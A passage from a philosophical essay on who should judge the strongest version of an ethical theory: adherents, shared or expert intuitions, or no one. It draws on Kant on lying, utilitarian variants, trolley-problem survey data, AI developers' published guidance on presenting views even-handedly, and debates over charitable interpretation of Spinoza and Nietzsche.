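Kant's theory soon shows why it matters who decides. A utilitarian might tell a strict Kantian, "I'll grant that we should never lie, because a firm rule protects trust." They now agree that it is wrong to lie to the murderer at the door. But the utilitarian's reason fails if a rule with a few exceptions would protect trust just as well, and it has little force against a lie that nobody could discover. A duty to oneself would forbid lying in both cases, so the Kantian has good reason to refuse the concession.

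All this is persuasive as advice about talking to people, but its implications for theories are less clear, because a theory can have better defences than anyone has yet given it. Bensinger does not deny this. He lists using steelmen to "help you think outside the box" among his good norms, so he and Davis disagree less about the value of repairing arguments than about how often to do it in conversation. Yudkowsky warns that it is a falsehood to credit people with a good argument they do not have. That is a reason not to present a reconstruction as somebody's opinion, but not a reason to avoid building one.

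### Which adherents to ask

Adherents of the same theory often disagree about what it requires. Suppose a sheriff can prevent a riot that would kill many people only by framing an innocent man. Act utilitarians judge each act by its own results, so they must conclude that the sheriff should frame him if that would lead to the best outcome. Rule utilitarians judge acts by the rules that would be best for people to generally accept. They can say that he should refuse, since a rule allowing officials to frame the innocent would do great harm.

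The act utilitarian J. J. C. Smart accepted the unwelcome verdict, though he admitted he was not happy about it. He accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship" for following a rule when breaking it would do more good, so he would not have approved a textbook that said the best version of utilitarianism avoids the verdict. A rule utilitarian would think a textbook that followed Smart presented the version critics find easiest to attack. With a little practice, each could pass the other's Ideological Turing Test, but that would not give them a text that both thought presented utilitarianism at its strongest.

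One could poll the theory's adherents. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, suggests how to do this for political disputes. When asked about a controversial topic, an AI should give an answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage of each side approving. Stray calls this "maximum equal approval" and intends it to improve on requiring only truthfulness, since carefully selected truths can still deceive.

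Suppose that 95% of act utilitarians and 60% of rule utilitarians approve of one account of utilitarianism, while 70% of each group approve of another. Stray's rule favours the second, even though more people would approve of the first if the groups were the same size. But the second account will almost certainly describe both versions of utilitarianism and explain where they differ. The rule is a good way to write an encyclopedia entry on utilitarianism, but it doesn't settle which version is strongest, because the voters have only said that they feel fairly included.

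Somebody also has to decide who counts as an adherent. An act utilitarian might exclude people who keep to a rule when breaking it would do more good, on the grounds that they have given up the theory. A strict Kantian could exclude Korsgaard for a similar reason. Asking the adherents therefore works best for a narrow position whose holders largely agree, such as Smart's kind of act utilitarianism. For a large family of views like Kantianism, the choice of whom to ask may decide the result before anyone has read the text.

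### When the adherents are wrong

Even unanimous adherents can share a mistake. Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness therefore a good to the aggregate of all persons. Critics have long objected that this gives no individual a reason to promote everyone's happiness. In the 1860s, a panel of Mill's admirers might well have approved a summary of utilitarianism that repeated his argument. Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought the argument had a gap and filled it with a separate principle, that one person's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. Sidgwick's version is better, at least as an argument, and the panel's approval of Mill's would not change that.

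A defender of the view can answer that we should show adherents the mistake and then ask what they think. Skinner's rule already includes part of this idea, since it concerns what an author could be brought to accept. Many of Mill's admirers would surely have welcomed Sidgwick's repair, which came from a fellow utilitarian and kept the conclusion they cared about.

This reply works well for gaps in reasoning but less well for alleged moral mistakes. If a strict Kantian hears the case of the murderer and still thinks the householder must not lie, we could say either that she has not yet seen the mistake or that she has seen everything relevant and disagrees. Anyone who insists on the first description is judging her answer by their own intuition, so the adherents are no longer the ones deciding.

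A theory's author can be especially hard to persuade to accept a revised version. Fichte presented his philosophy as faithful to the spirit of Kant's, and in 1799 Kant published a declaration disowning it. Kant was discussing Fichte's theory of knowledge, not lying, but he might well have responded to Korsgaard in a similar way. If he had rejected her version, we would have known that it was not his, but we would still have had to read her arguments to find out whether it was better.

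Adherents are also a self-selected group. People who find the ban on lying monstrous seldom become strict Kantians, so a poll of strict Kantians will tend to favour the ban whatever its merits. Their opinion still has some value, because they are likely to know the best arguments for the ban and to notice when an outsider has left one out. But they are less likely to notice how weak those arguments look to someone who doesn't share the intuition behind them.

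### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

AI developers have also had to choose a standard, because people often ask chatbots to explain views that the chatbots do not express as their own. Anthropic's standard is close to the adherents'. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, describes the values and behaviour the company wants them to have. It says Claude should be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold, and able to put that case in terms that people who hold those positions would recognise and endorse.

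Like Mill, Askell and colleagues ask for strength and recognition together. The standard is part of their guidance on even-handedness, which compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on both sides of moral as well as political divisions. One of their examples of a question on which reasonable people disagree is the ethics of abortion. The guidance therefore covers moral positions, and nothing in the standard would exclude an ethical theory such as Kantianism, although its main concern is public controversy and not the rival versions of a theory. (Karnofsky is one of the constitution's named authors, though this does not tell us who wrote the line about recognition.)

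The standard does not cover cases where Kantians disagree with one another, or where most of them would reject the strongest version of their theory. This is consistent with the rest of the constitution, in which Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating good values and judgement to laying down strict rules. By good values they mean care, ethical motivation and the practical wisdom to apply them, not a fixed list of correct answers. Claude therefore has to use its own judgement where the adherents do not settle the matter.

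The *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), OpenAI's published rules for its models, says that on topics with several perspectives they should describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support. The models should present the strongest arguments for each position and give each position attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. OpenAI does not require that the people who hold a view would recognise it in the result. The closest requirement is that the models represent less mainstream cultural, religious and political traditions respectfully and in their proper context.

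This standard extends beyond politics. On moral questions such as euthanasia, OpenAI says the model should generally give the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. The exception is fundamental human rights violations, such as genocide and slavery, which the model should clearly call wrong. OpenAI has no separate rule for ethical theories. If the general rule covers them, a model explaining Kant on lying should give the best arguments for the ban, but little space if few people accept the ban. A strict Kantian might reasonably object, since the dispute is about whether the ban's unpopularity should matter.

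Users can also ask for one side only, and OpenAI wants its models to comply in most cases. Some of its sample answers would do better than others in Caplan's chat room. When a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader, the approved answer opens by noting that he was not necessarily good in a moral sense and that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths. No admirer of Stalin would begin like that. In another example, a developer has told the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. An opponent might well have written the approved reply, which calls the policy "inherently contradictory" and includes no disclaimer.

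The Stalin example shows that a developer can ask for strong arguments without asking for a statement that adherents would accept as their own. There are still good reasons for the disclaimer, and it is not obvious that a chatbot should try to pass for one of Stalin's admirers.

OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says the guidance is now arranged around five underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new text philosophically and practically similar to the old. He thinks the contrast with Anthropic has, if anything, widened, because OpenAI still relies on principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

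A few months earlier, OpenAI had explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that objectivity is a default that users and developers can override, but only with an explicit instruction, so that any change of standpoint is visible. OpenAI adds that models often work in areas with no single moral answer everyone can agree on, and that greater intelligence will not tell a model which trade-offs to make. A user who wants Kantianism as a strict Kantian would defend it should therefore say so. If a user asks only for "the best version", the model has no stated standpoint to follow and must find a standard elsewhere.

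Both companies are describing what they intend. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution, and OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. So only tests can show whose standard the models apply.

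## The view that widely shared or expert judgements should decide

Someone reconstructing a theory may have moral intuitions that hardly anyone else has, and the theory's adherents may share an intuition that most people find off-putting. To correct for both, the reconstructor could rank versions of the theory by how well they fit the judgements of most people, or of the people best qualified to judge. Korsgaard was partly doing this when she reported that most people think we ought to lie to the murderer at the door.

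Most people and the best-qualified people are different groups, though, and they seem to disagree about one of the best-known cases in ethics.

### How reflective equilibrium works

Philosophers who appeal to shared judgements seldom accept them without scrutiny. They use reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. Rawls began with considered judgements, those most likely to reflect our moral capacities without distortion. The person judging must be reasonably well informed, must not be frightened or upset, and must not stand to gain or lose by the answer. He also excluded hesitant judgements. A householder with a murderer on the doorstep is presumably frightened, so the judgement to use is the one he would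 make about the case later, when calm.

These conditions do not restrict the content of the judgement. A calm, well-informed and disinterested person can be confident that Kant was right about lying, and even the judgement that we ought to kill people at random could qualify. Most defenders of the method accept this, because they want to reject bad judgements later, when they consider all the competing theories. Some of them also think Rawls was wrong to discard hesitant judgements. Someone with far-right convictions may feel a faint, uncertain attraction to equality, and discarding it would remove what might have led them to change their mind.

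Adjustment can begin wherever a principle and a judgement conflict. Suppose a utilitarian judges that a sheriff must not frame an innocent man to prevent a riot. She can give up the judgement, as Smart did, or amend the principle, as rule utilitarians do. She then tests the result on further cases, which may force more changes, and continues until her principles and judgements agree. Any judgement can be revised. Rawls called even our firmest convictions, such as those against religious intolerance, "provisional fixed points".

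How far reflective equilibrium moves a person from her starting judgements depends on what else she considers. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* (Knight 2006) describes a narrow equilibrium as one person's considered judgements together with a small set of principles that systematises them, much as a grammar describes what a speaker can already do. In a wide equilibrium, she also considers rival moral conceptions and the philosophical arguments for them, and she can draw on background theories from psychology, economics and other fields. Someone brought up to think that lying is always wrong would probably end a narrow process with a more orderly version of that belief. In a wide process, she would have to consider Constant's objection, Korsgaard's theory and the utilitarian alternative, and her view might change greatly.

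Rawls preferred wide reflective equilibrium but doubted that anyone could reach it, because it requires considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument. He settled for comparing his own theory with a few familiar rivals. Philosophers who reconstruct Kant's or Mill's theory face a similar limit, so they can claim only that their version is the best of those someone has compared.

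Norman Daniels, who did much to develop wide equilibrium, added that a background theory should have some support besides the judgements it is supposed to back up, so that the argument isn't circular. A Kantian might defend the ban on lying with a theory of human dignity, but accept that theory only because lying seems always wrong. The theory would then make the position look better supported without adding any support to the original judgement.

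### One person's judgements or the public's

In *Reflective equilibrium*, Baderin (2017) distinguishes who supplies the judgements and principles from who adjusts them. For Daniels, and for the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, the individual philosopher does both. Scanlon calls the search for equilibrium "essentially a first-person enterprise". On this account, reflective equilibrium gives reconstructors a more disciplined way to use their own judgement, but it does not yet give us a shared standard.

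Two conscientious people can therefore reach different equilibria, and Rawls accepted that even one person might have more than one available. Scanlon advises tracing such a disagreement to its source. The two people may have started with different judgements, considered different principles, or chosen differently when a principle and a judgement conflicted. At each point, we should ask which of them chose better. This is a good way to find mistakes, but whoever asks has to rely on their own sense of which choice was better.

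One could make the method less personal by admitting only judgements on which the public broadly agrees. Daniels considered this and rejected it, arguing that we would be looking for consensus too early and would lose possibilities we ought to reflect on. The history of moral reform supports him, since wherever most people accepted slavery, this rule would have excluded the judgements of the first people to oppose it.

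For their book *Disadvantage*, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and people who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response to the interviewees' own theories and intuitions. Baderin thinks this expects too much, and proposes that philosophers take only the public's judgements about particular cases, while still supplying the principles and making the adjustments themselves.

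Baderin's reason is that philosophers' judgements about cases are not independent of the principles they already hold. When an act utilitarian says that the sheriff should frame the innocent man, the answer may come from the theory it was supposed to test. People who have never heard of utilitarianism cannot make that mistake. This is a strong argument against consulting only experts, but the Stanford entry points out that members of the public do not revise their judgements in the light of the principles, although the point of the method was to adjust each to fit the other.

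### Hooker's use of shared convictions

In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), the philosopher Brad Hooker defends a form of rule consequentialism, the family of theories that includes rule utilitarianism, largely because it fits what people already believe. On his version, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation internalized it. Good results are gains in well-being, with some extra weight for the worst off. The difficulty of teaching a code counts against it, so a simple code can be better than a subtle one that few people could learn.

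Hooker's main argument for this theory is that it matches and ties together the moral convictions we have after careful reflection better than its rivals do, and that it also helps with questions on which we disagree or are unsure. He does not derive it from a duty to do as much good as possible. Act utilitarianism conflicts with many of those convictions. It requires us to break a promise whenever doing so would produce slightly more good, and to go on giving to strangers until another gift would harm us more than it helped them. Hooker's ideal code includes rules against killing, stealing and promise-breaking, a rule that we should prevent disasters even if this means breaking the other rules, and a duty to help the needy that stops well short of requiring us to ruin ourselves. This code would almost certainly allow the householder to lie, since an exception for saving an innocent life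 is easy to teach.

Hooker also uses these convictions to answer Smart's charge of rule worship. He replies that a rule consequentialist need not have an overriding aim of doing the most good, and can accept the theory because it fits our considered convictions and explains them by a single impartial principle. This answers the charge but leaves the theory heavily dependent on the convictions. Smart already knew that most people would recoil from his verdict on the sheriff, and an act utilitarian who thinks little of such convictions has been given no reason to switch.

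In *Moral Intuitions in Reflective Equilibrium*, Brophy (2009) uses a similar method but reaches a different version of utilitarianism. Brophy first tries to filter out intuitions with suspect causal origins, then adjusts the theory, the remaining intuitions and the background theories to fit one another. The result is a "dispositional utilitarianism", which Brophy defends against cases such as that of the framed innocent man. Two philosophers can therefore both use wide equilibrium to look for the most defensible utilitarianism and recommend different versions, partly because they trust different intuitions.

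Hooker's argument also depends on who "we" are and on how many people must share a conviction before it counts. Yet it may not matter whether a conviction is shared. In *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, Herok (2023) distinguishes between relying on a claim that happens to be intuitive and treating its intuitiveness as evidence that it is true. Herok argues that ethicists do only the first, although many of them say they do the second. If so, Hooker's convictions are premises that most readers will grant, and their popularity makes the argument persuasive to more people but doesn't make its conclusion more likely to be true.

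Shared judgements can correct a reconstructor's own only if the agreement is itself evidence. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 when it can be. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 60% chance of being right, and none influences another. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong equally often. Widespread agreement on a moral question is therefore good evidence if people tend to be better than chance at such questions and have made up their minds independently. We cannot directly check the first condition in ethics, but we can learn something about the second.

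### How far people agree about trolley cases

Most of the evidence on how moral judgements vary concerns the trolley problem. In the Switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it to a side track where it will kill one. In the Footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. The man's death is the means of saving the five, while the death on the side track is a side effect. An act utilitarian who takes the cases at face value will treat them alike, because each act kills one person to save five. Kant's humanity formula seems to condemn the push, since pushing the man uses him merely as a means.

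Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars that also offered the traditional trolley cases. Visitors saw the cases in random order in one of ten languages, and chose between two pictures of what a man in blue should do. Averaged across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice the one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the one person's body did not stop it.

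The order was the same in all 42 countries, with Switch the most acceptable and Footbridge the least, but the levels of acceptance differed a good deal. People in the United States, for instance, were much more willing to sacrifice the one person than people in China or Japan. Awad and colleagues conclude that the shared order probably reflects basic features of human thinking, while culture strongly influences answers about Footbridge.

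They also found more support for sacrifice in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Earlier research had shown that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others. Where friends are hard to replace, it may be risky to hold that opinion, or at least to express it. The correlation between countries doesn't prove this explanation. But if it is right, some people's verdicts partly reflect what their neighbours would think of them, and Condorcet's condition of independence fails.

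The sample was huge but far from representative of the world's population. Of the roughly 20,000 visitors who gave their personal details, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. Agreement among such people across 42 countries is impressive, but it may overstate how much those countries' populations agree.

Philosophers answered similar questions in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey. Its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly from English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. On Switch, 63% accepted or leaned towards diverting the trolley and 13% towards leaving it alone. On Footbridge, 22% favoured pushing and 56% favoured not pushing. The rest gave other answers, such as that the question was unclear or that neither option was right. The website's visitors could not give such answers, so the fairest comparison leaves them out.

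| Case | Website visitors who would sacrifice one | Philosophers who would | Philosophers who would, leaving out other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 81% | 63% | 83% |
| Footbridge | 51% | 22% | 28% |

In this comparison, the two groups agree almost exactly about Switch but disagree sharply about Footbridge. Some of the gap may come from age, since the visitors were young and younger people have become more accepting of such sacrifices. Whatever its cause, the gap is a problem for anyone who hopes that "widely shared or expert" judgements form a single standard. If verdicts on Footbridge were the test, the visitors would be evenly split between a version of utilitarianism that requires the push and one that forbids it, while the philosophers would clearly prefer the second.

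### Agreement on a verdict and agreement on a version

The philosophers agreed less about theories than about cases. On normative ethics, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics (which starts from good character), 32% towards deontology (which includes Kant's theory) and 31% towards consequentialism. Respondents could choose more than one family, and no family was the only choice of more than 25%. Expert opinion doesn't favour one family of theories, and the question did not distinguish the versions within a family.

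People's verdicts are a poor guide to the version of a theory they would choose. In the survey, 532 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism, but only 382 favoured pushing the man. Even if all 382 were consequentialists, another 150 consequentialists did not give the answer that act utilitarianism seems to require. Some of them may be rule consequentialists like Hooker. Others may be act consequentialists who doubt that pushing a stranger off a bridge would ever turn out for the best, and a few may have skipped the question. We can't tell from the totals which of these explanations apply.

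Lying to the murderer raises the same difficulty. Suppose nearly everyone agrees that the householder may lie. That counts against the strict version of Kant's theory, but several other versions permit the lie, including Korsgaard's two-level theory, one that borrows Constant's idea of a right to the truth, and one that adds an exception for threats to life. To choose among them, we would have to decide whether the exception is arbitrary, how much complexity is acceptable, and what each version implies in other cases, such as that of a murderer who openly announces his purpose.

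Some people who accept the popular verdict may still prefer the strict version. To find out how many do, researchers would have to ask people to rank several complete versions after showing them the verdicts and drawbacks of each. Neither Awad and colleagues' study nor the PhilPapers Survey did this. Their results show which verdicts a version must accommodate to be popular, but not how much those verdicts should count.

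Members of the public might struggle with this task, since few of them have compared moral theories before. This is the best reason to turn to philosophers, who compare such theories for a living.

### Whether philosophers are better judges

Many experiments have shown that people's answers to moral questions change with details that ought not to matter. McDonald et al. (2021) pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, on whether people judge the same choice differently when its description stresses the good side (lives saved) or the bad (lives lost). In experiments that compared separate groups, the average difference was half a standard deviation, which psychologists regard as moderate. McDonald et al. also found evidence of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results, which usually makes effects look larger than they are.

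Some philosophers reply with the expertise defence, which holds that experiments on beginners give no more reason to doubt professionals' trained intuitions about ethics than to doubt mathematicians' intuitions about mathematics. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out that this defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less subject to influences that have nothing to do with the truth. The gap on Footbridge fits the first requirement but is not evidence for or against the second.

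Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, tested the second by changing the order in which people read pairs of cases. Besides trolley problems, they used cases about moral luck, such as two drunk drivers, only one of whom happens to kill someone, and cases that contrast doing harm with allowing it. Order affected the philosophers about as much as it affected the two comparison groups. It even seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect, for example, says that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who read the footbridge case first.

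*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), by the same two researchers, reports a larger experiment that tested whether these philosophers had answered too quickly or knew too little about the cases. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, nearly all of them American. Each person rated Switch and one other case on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The other case was either Push, a version of Footbridge, or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor under the victim. The researchers made half the participants wait 15 seconds before answering and told them to consider arguments on both sides and different ways of describing the case.

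The order mattered most for Switch, which received an average rating of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2, slightly on the bad side of neutral, when it came second. People who have just condemned a push seem to become stricter about the switch. As a result, 24% of all participants gave Push and Switch the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second. Philosophers were no steadier than the others, and the delay made no difference to the size of the effect. Among professors who specialised in ethics, the share who rated the two cases in their pair alike went from 26% to 56% when the order was reversed. That comparison included only 99 specialists, so we shouldn't conclude that they are worse than other philosophers, but there is no sign that they are better. The order also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about trolley problems.

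These results matter for choosing a version because act utilitarians treat the two cases alike and Kantians usually do not. If a panel of ethicists ranked versions of utilitarianism after reading standard examples, the order of the examples might affect how attractive they found the act-utilitarian version.

Even so, participants on average judged pushing worse than switching in both orders, so the order changed the size of the difference but not its direction. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also failed to reproduce their earlier result about principles. This time, 59% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect after reading Switch first and 62% after reading it second. Ranking versions of a theory is more like endorsing a principle than reacting to a single story, so the evidence of instability is weakest for the judgements that matter most to a panel's ranking.

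Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), tested moral philosophers and laypeople for five other biases. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a noise that will draw a shark away from five swimmers and towards a fisherman. Some participants read that this would result in the swimmers "being saved", others that it would result in the fisherman "being killed". The wording clearly influenced laypeople, but the experiment detected no effect on philosophers. Philosophers did show a better-known effect, in which people become more willing to gamble with lives when a choice is described in terms of deaths. Across all five scenarios, the bias was somewhat smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann conclude that philosophers may have an advantage in some cases, and that nobody can tell which ones by reflection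 alone.

Training could still improve moral judgement in ways that these experiments don't measure. A philosopher who is easily swayed by the wording or order of cases might still notice morally important features that other people overlook. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues against the sceptics that philosophers do get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. Students and colleagues certainly tell them when a judgement seems odd.

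The trouble is that a philosopher who misjudges a moral case learns of it only from other people's intuitions, and most of those people had a similar education. In chess, by contrast, a player who misjudges a position loses the game, whoever taught her. Feedback from similarly educated people could make philosophers more accurate or just more alike, and an outsider would have difficulty telling which had happened.

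Selection may add to the effect, because a student who thinks the accepted verdicts on trolley cases are wrong, or that the cases are silly, may be less likely to go on to a doctorate and a job in philosophy. The experiments don't measure this, but the samples show how narrow the pool of experts is. The organisers of the PhilPapers Survey wrote no questions drawn from non-Western or non-analytic traditions because they could not find any that enough respondents would know, and they later said they could have done more to reflect the diversity of philosophy. If 101 ethicists learned their verdicts from the same few teachers and examples, their agreement is much weaker evidence than Condorcet's calculation suggests.

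Mathematicians also learn within one tradition, but that doesn't discredit their theorems, because a student can check a proof line by line. Part of a philosopher's work can be checked in the same way. Korsgaard and Pruss disagree about whether the universal-law formula permits the lie, and specialists are the right people to ask about that. But the evidence so far gives little reason to trust a poll of ethicists over a poll of other people who have thought calmly about whether the lie would be wrong.

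## The view that no single version should be called the strongest

None of the candidates so far has a clearly better claim than the others to decide which version of a theory is strongest, so one response is not to call any version the strongest. A textbook author could just report what Kant wrote about lying, or could set out several Kantian theories, say where each came from, and let readers choose.

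Historians of philosophy have made most of the arguments against calling any single version of a theory the strongest. They worry mainly that interpreters credit dead philosophers with opinions they never held, but many of their arguments also apply to someone who calls a modern revision "the best Kantianism".

### Melamed on taming Spinoza

Melamed (2013), in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*, describes how charitable interpretation usually works. A past philosopher makes a statement, S, that we find plainly unacceptable when taken literally. We think the philosopher was too great a mind to have believed anything so foolish, so we credit them with another statement, S′, which we can accept and which may even be the opposite of S. Attempts to explain away Kant's essay on lying as bad temper or exaggeration look rather like this.

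Melamed's main examples concern Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that there is only one substance, God or Nature, and that everything else is a "mode" of it. Scholars disagree about what modes are. In 1984 Jonathan Bennett argued that they could not be tropes, because tropes "are nonsense". A trope is a particular instance of a property, such as the redness of one apple rather than redness in general. By 2001 Bennett had decided that tropes were "just fine" and that Spinoza's modes were tropes. Melamed admires Bennett for changing his mind about tropes, but asks why that should have changed the views in a text from 1677. The explanation may be innocent, since someone who thinks an idea makes no sense will have trouble recognising it in an old book. But the reason Bennett gave in 1984 was that tropes are nonsense, which is not evidence about what Spinoza thought.

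The metaphysician Jonathan Schaffer distinguishes two kinds of monism. Existence monism is the view that exactly one concrete thing exists. Priority monism allows that there are many things, such as hands and planets, but holds that only the universe is basic and that the rest depend on it. Schaffer would read Spinoza, Hegel and several others as priority monists if their texts can sustain it. He considers this the charitable reading because existence monism conflicts with truisms such as G. E. Moore's remark that here is one hand and here is another. Melamed points out that Spinoza often puts parts before wholes, so the one substance can't come before its modes in the way priority monism says a whole comes before its parts. Schaffer's rule allows for such evidence, since it applies only if the texts can sustain the reading. But someone who hopes to find the milder reading may be slow to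 notice that they don't.

Edwin Curley and Gregory Walski openly state a similar rule. They would not attribute a tremendously implausible view to a great dead philosopher without pretty strong textual evidence. Melamed replies that nobody should attribute any view to anyone without such evidence. Stern thinks this can't be quite right, since he would happily credit Nietzsche with believing that London is north of Paris, although as far as he knows Nietzsche never wrote so. Interpreters have to assume some ordinary beliefs like this one. They can do so safely because nearly everyone in Nietzsche's position shared them, but a disputed philosophical claim is rarely so widely shared.

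Melamed also complains that these rules rely on common sense without saying whether an intuition must be shared by 60% of people, 70% or 98%. The choice matters. In the PhilPapers Survey, 63% of philosophers favoured diverting the trolley in Switch, and 56% favoured not pushing the man in Footbridge. At a threshold of 60%, only the first view would count as common sense among philosophers. At 70% neither would, unless we counted only the respondents who chose one of the two main options in each case, and then both would.

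Melamed's most important argument is that a charitable interpreter who removes an old book's disagreement with us also removes the best reason to read it. Old books come from societies with different assumptions, so they are a rare source of well-argued cases against beliefs we have never thought to question. Melamed needs Spinoza for Spinoza's own positions, since he can already find those of Quine, Davidson or Schaffer in their own work.

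The loss is easiest to see in political examples. The historian Jonathan Israel traces to Spinoza's school a set of modern values that includes toleration, democracy, and racial and sexual equality. Melamed compares these values with what Spinoza wrote. Spinoza held that women do not by nature have equal right with men. He would have let religious minorities build as many houses of worship as they wished, but only small and scattered ones, while the temples of the national religion were large and magnificent. He preferred democracy to monarchy, but largely because he thought a big assembly was less likely than a single ruler to settle on something mad. He also wanted the state to use religion to keep the masses obedient. A reader who meets only the liberal Spinoza can take for granted that this policy is wrong, instead of having to work out why.

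Kant's ban on lying is useful in the same way. Someone who has always assumed that saving a life excuses a lie will have to think about why if the textbook version of Kant's theory forbids it. Korsgaard's theory may challenge other assumptions, but most readers already agree with her on this point.

Melamed does not recommend history for its own sake. He says historians always choose what seems relevant to them, which is why there are many dissertations on Hitler and very few on the rhinos of twelfth-century Sumatra. He does not object to deliberate anachronism, and he allows charity when an author makes explicitly contradictory claims within one text. Even then, he thinks the interpreter should first ask whether the author intended the contradiction, changed position while writing, or was undecided.

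He also wants the views we study to be well argued, which brings back some of the difficulty he hoped to avoid. Somebody has to judge whether Spinoza's argument for an unwelcome conclusion is good, and that is a judgement of strength, even if we make it to find a view worth arguing against rather than one to accept.

### Schwitzgebel's case for uncharitable reading

Eric Schwitzgebel reads old philosophy to get some distance from the assumptions of his own time. In *Against Charity in the History of Philosophy* (2017), he supposes that a text allows four interpretations, from A, the most sensible, to D, the strangest. Charity favours A, which is the least likely to teach him anything, so he proposes a Principle of Anti-Charity, which favours D.

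Schwitzgebel expects the complaint that this puts usefulness before accuracy, and replies that strange readings are often accurate. They tend to stay close to what the text says, whereas charitable readers are more likely to say that the author wrote one thing and meant another. What seems sensible also varies between cultures. Philosophy is so hard that even great philosophers contradict themselves and miss obvious counterexamples, so we should expect such mistakes in their books. Some authors may not have wanted a coherent position, and Schwitzgebel thinks the ancient Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi was one of them.

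These are good reasons to distrust charity, but they don't justify a general preference for the strange. Anti-Charity also means choosing a reading for its effect on the reader, and what seems strange depends on who is reading. Critics can have their own motives too. When they use Edward's simple-model technique, for instance, they can choose a reading because it suits their objection.

In the comments on Schwitzgebel's post, Roman Altshuler argued that a text can challenge your views only if much of it seems reasonable to you, and that otherwise it merely reminds you that other people think differently. Schwitzgebel conceded the point. Kenny Pearce, also in the comments, said that most historians already use "charity" in a milder sense, to mean not attributing to philosophers views that they themselves would have thought mistaken in their own context. For instance, hardly any serious historian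 now plays down Leibniz's belief in God, because calling an early modern philosopher a theist is no insult.

Pearce would also expect more consistency from some authors than from others. System-builders such as Spinoza work hard to avoid contradictions, while Locke may not have worried much about them. Kant was surely a system-builder too, which strengthens the case that he meant the ban on lying.

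### Finlayson on charity and politics

The political philosopher Lorna Finlayson thinks that people use charity to introduce their politics without saying so. In Oxford Political Review's *An Interview with Dr Lorna Finlayson* (2021), she says she isn't against being charitable, but that what counts as charitable depends on political assumptions that we have to "plug in". She thinks liberal philosophers plug in liberal assumptions and then present the result as ordinary good practice.

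Koshka Duff's 2015 review of *The political is political*, Finlayson's book on the subject, gives an example of this double standard. Philosophers readily dismiss Marx as refuted by history, but they don't count the bloodier episodes of liberal history against Mill. A charitable reader of Mill separates his ideals from what liberal governments did. Anyone who refuses to do the same for Marx needs to explain the difference. There may be a good explanation, for example that one theory recommended the methods used in its name and the other did not, but whoever offers it is making a political argument.

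Lockard (2023), in *The Charitability Gap*, argues that philosophers also distribute charity unevenly. She says they call for it when someone criticises racist or sexist texts, and demand it disproportionately from colleagues whom the profession already marginalises. She still hesitates to abandon charity. Stern cites Finlayson's argument with some sympathy, but adds that one could hardly claim charity has this effect every time.

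Finlayson's argument is also a problem for people who want nobody's judgement to decide. She calls the search for truly neutral norms "a fool's errand", and she objects to philosophers disguising their assumptions, not to their having any. An author who lists five versions of utilitarianism without ranking them also has assumptions, and they may be harder to see in a list than in a ranking.

### Stern on Leiter and the "best Nietzsche"

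Leiter finds two theories of the will in Nietzsche and lets current science choose between them. Stern objects partly because experiments that psychologists ran long after Nietzsche's death can't show which theory he was committed to, even if they may show which one is true. Nietzsche need not have been committed to either, and may just have said different things in different places.

In *Nietzsche's Theory of the Will*, a short blog post about the paper, Leiter (2007) describes the paper as exegesis that also shows how recent empirical psychology supports Nietzsche's theory. But if the psychology helped to pick the theory, its support is weak evidence of Nietzsche's foresight. Some passages do support the theory, and Leiter goes beyond the texts only in treating it as Nietzsche's final view. Katsafanas, reviewing a later book by Leiter, writes that it presents Nietzsche as nearly infallible.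 An interpreter who uses psychology to resolve conflicts in the texts will tend to find the author right.

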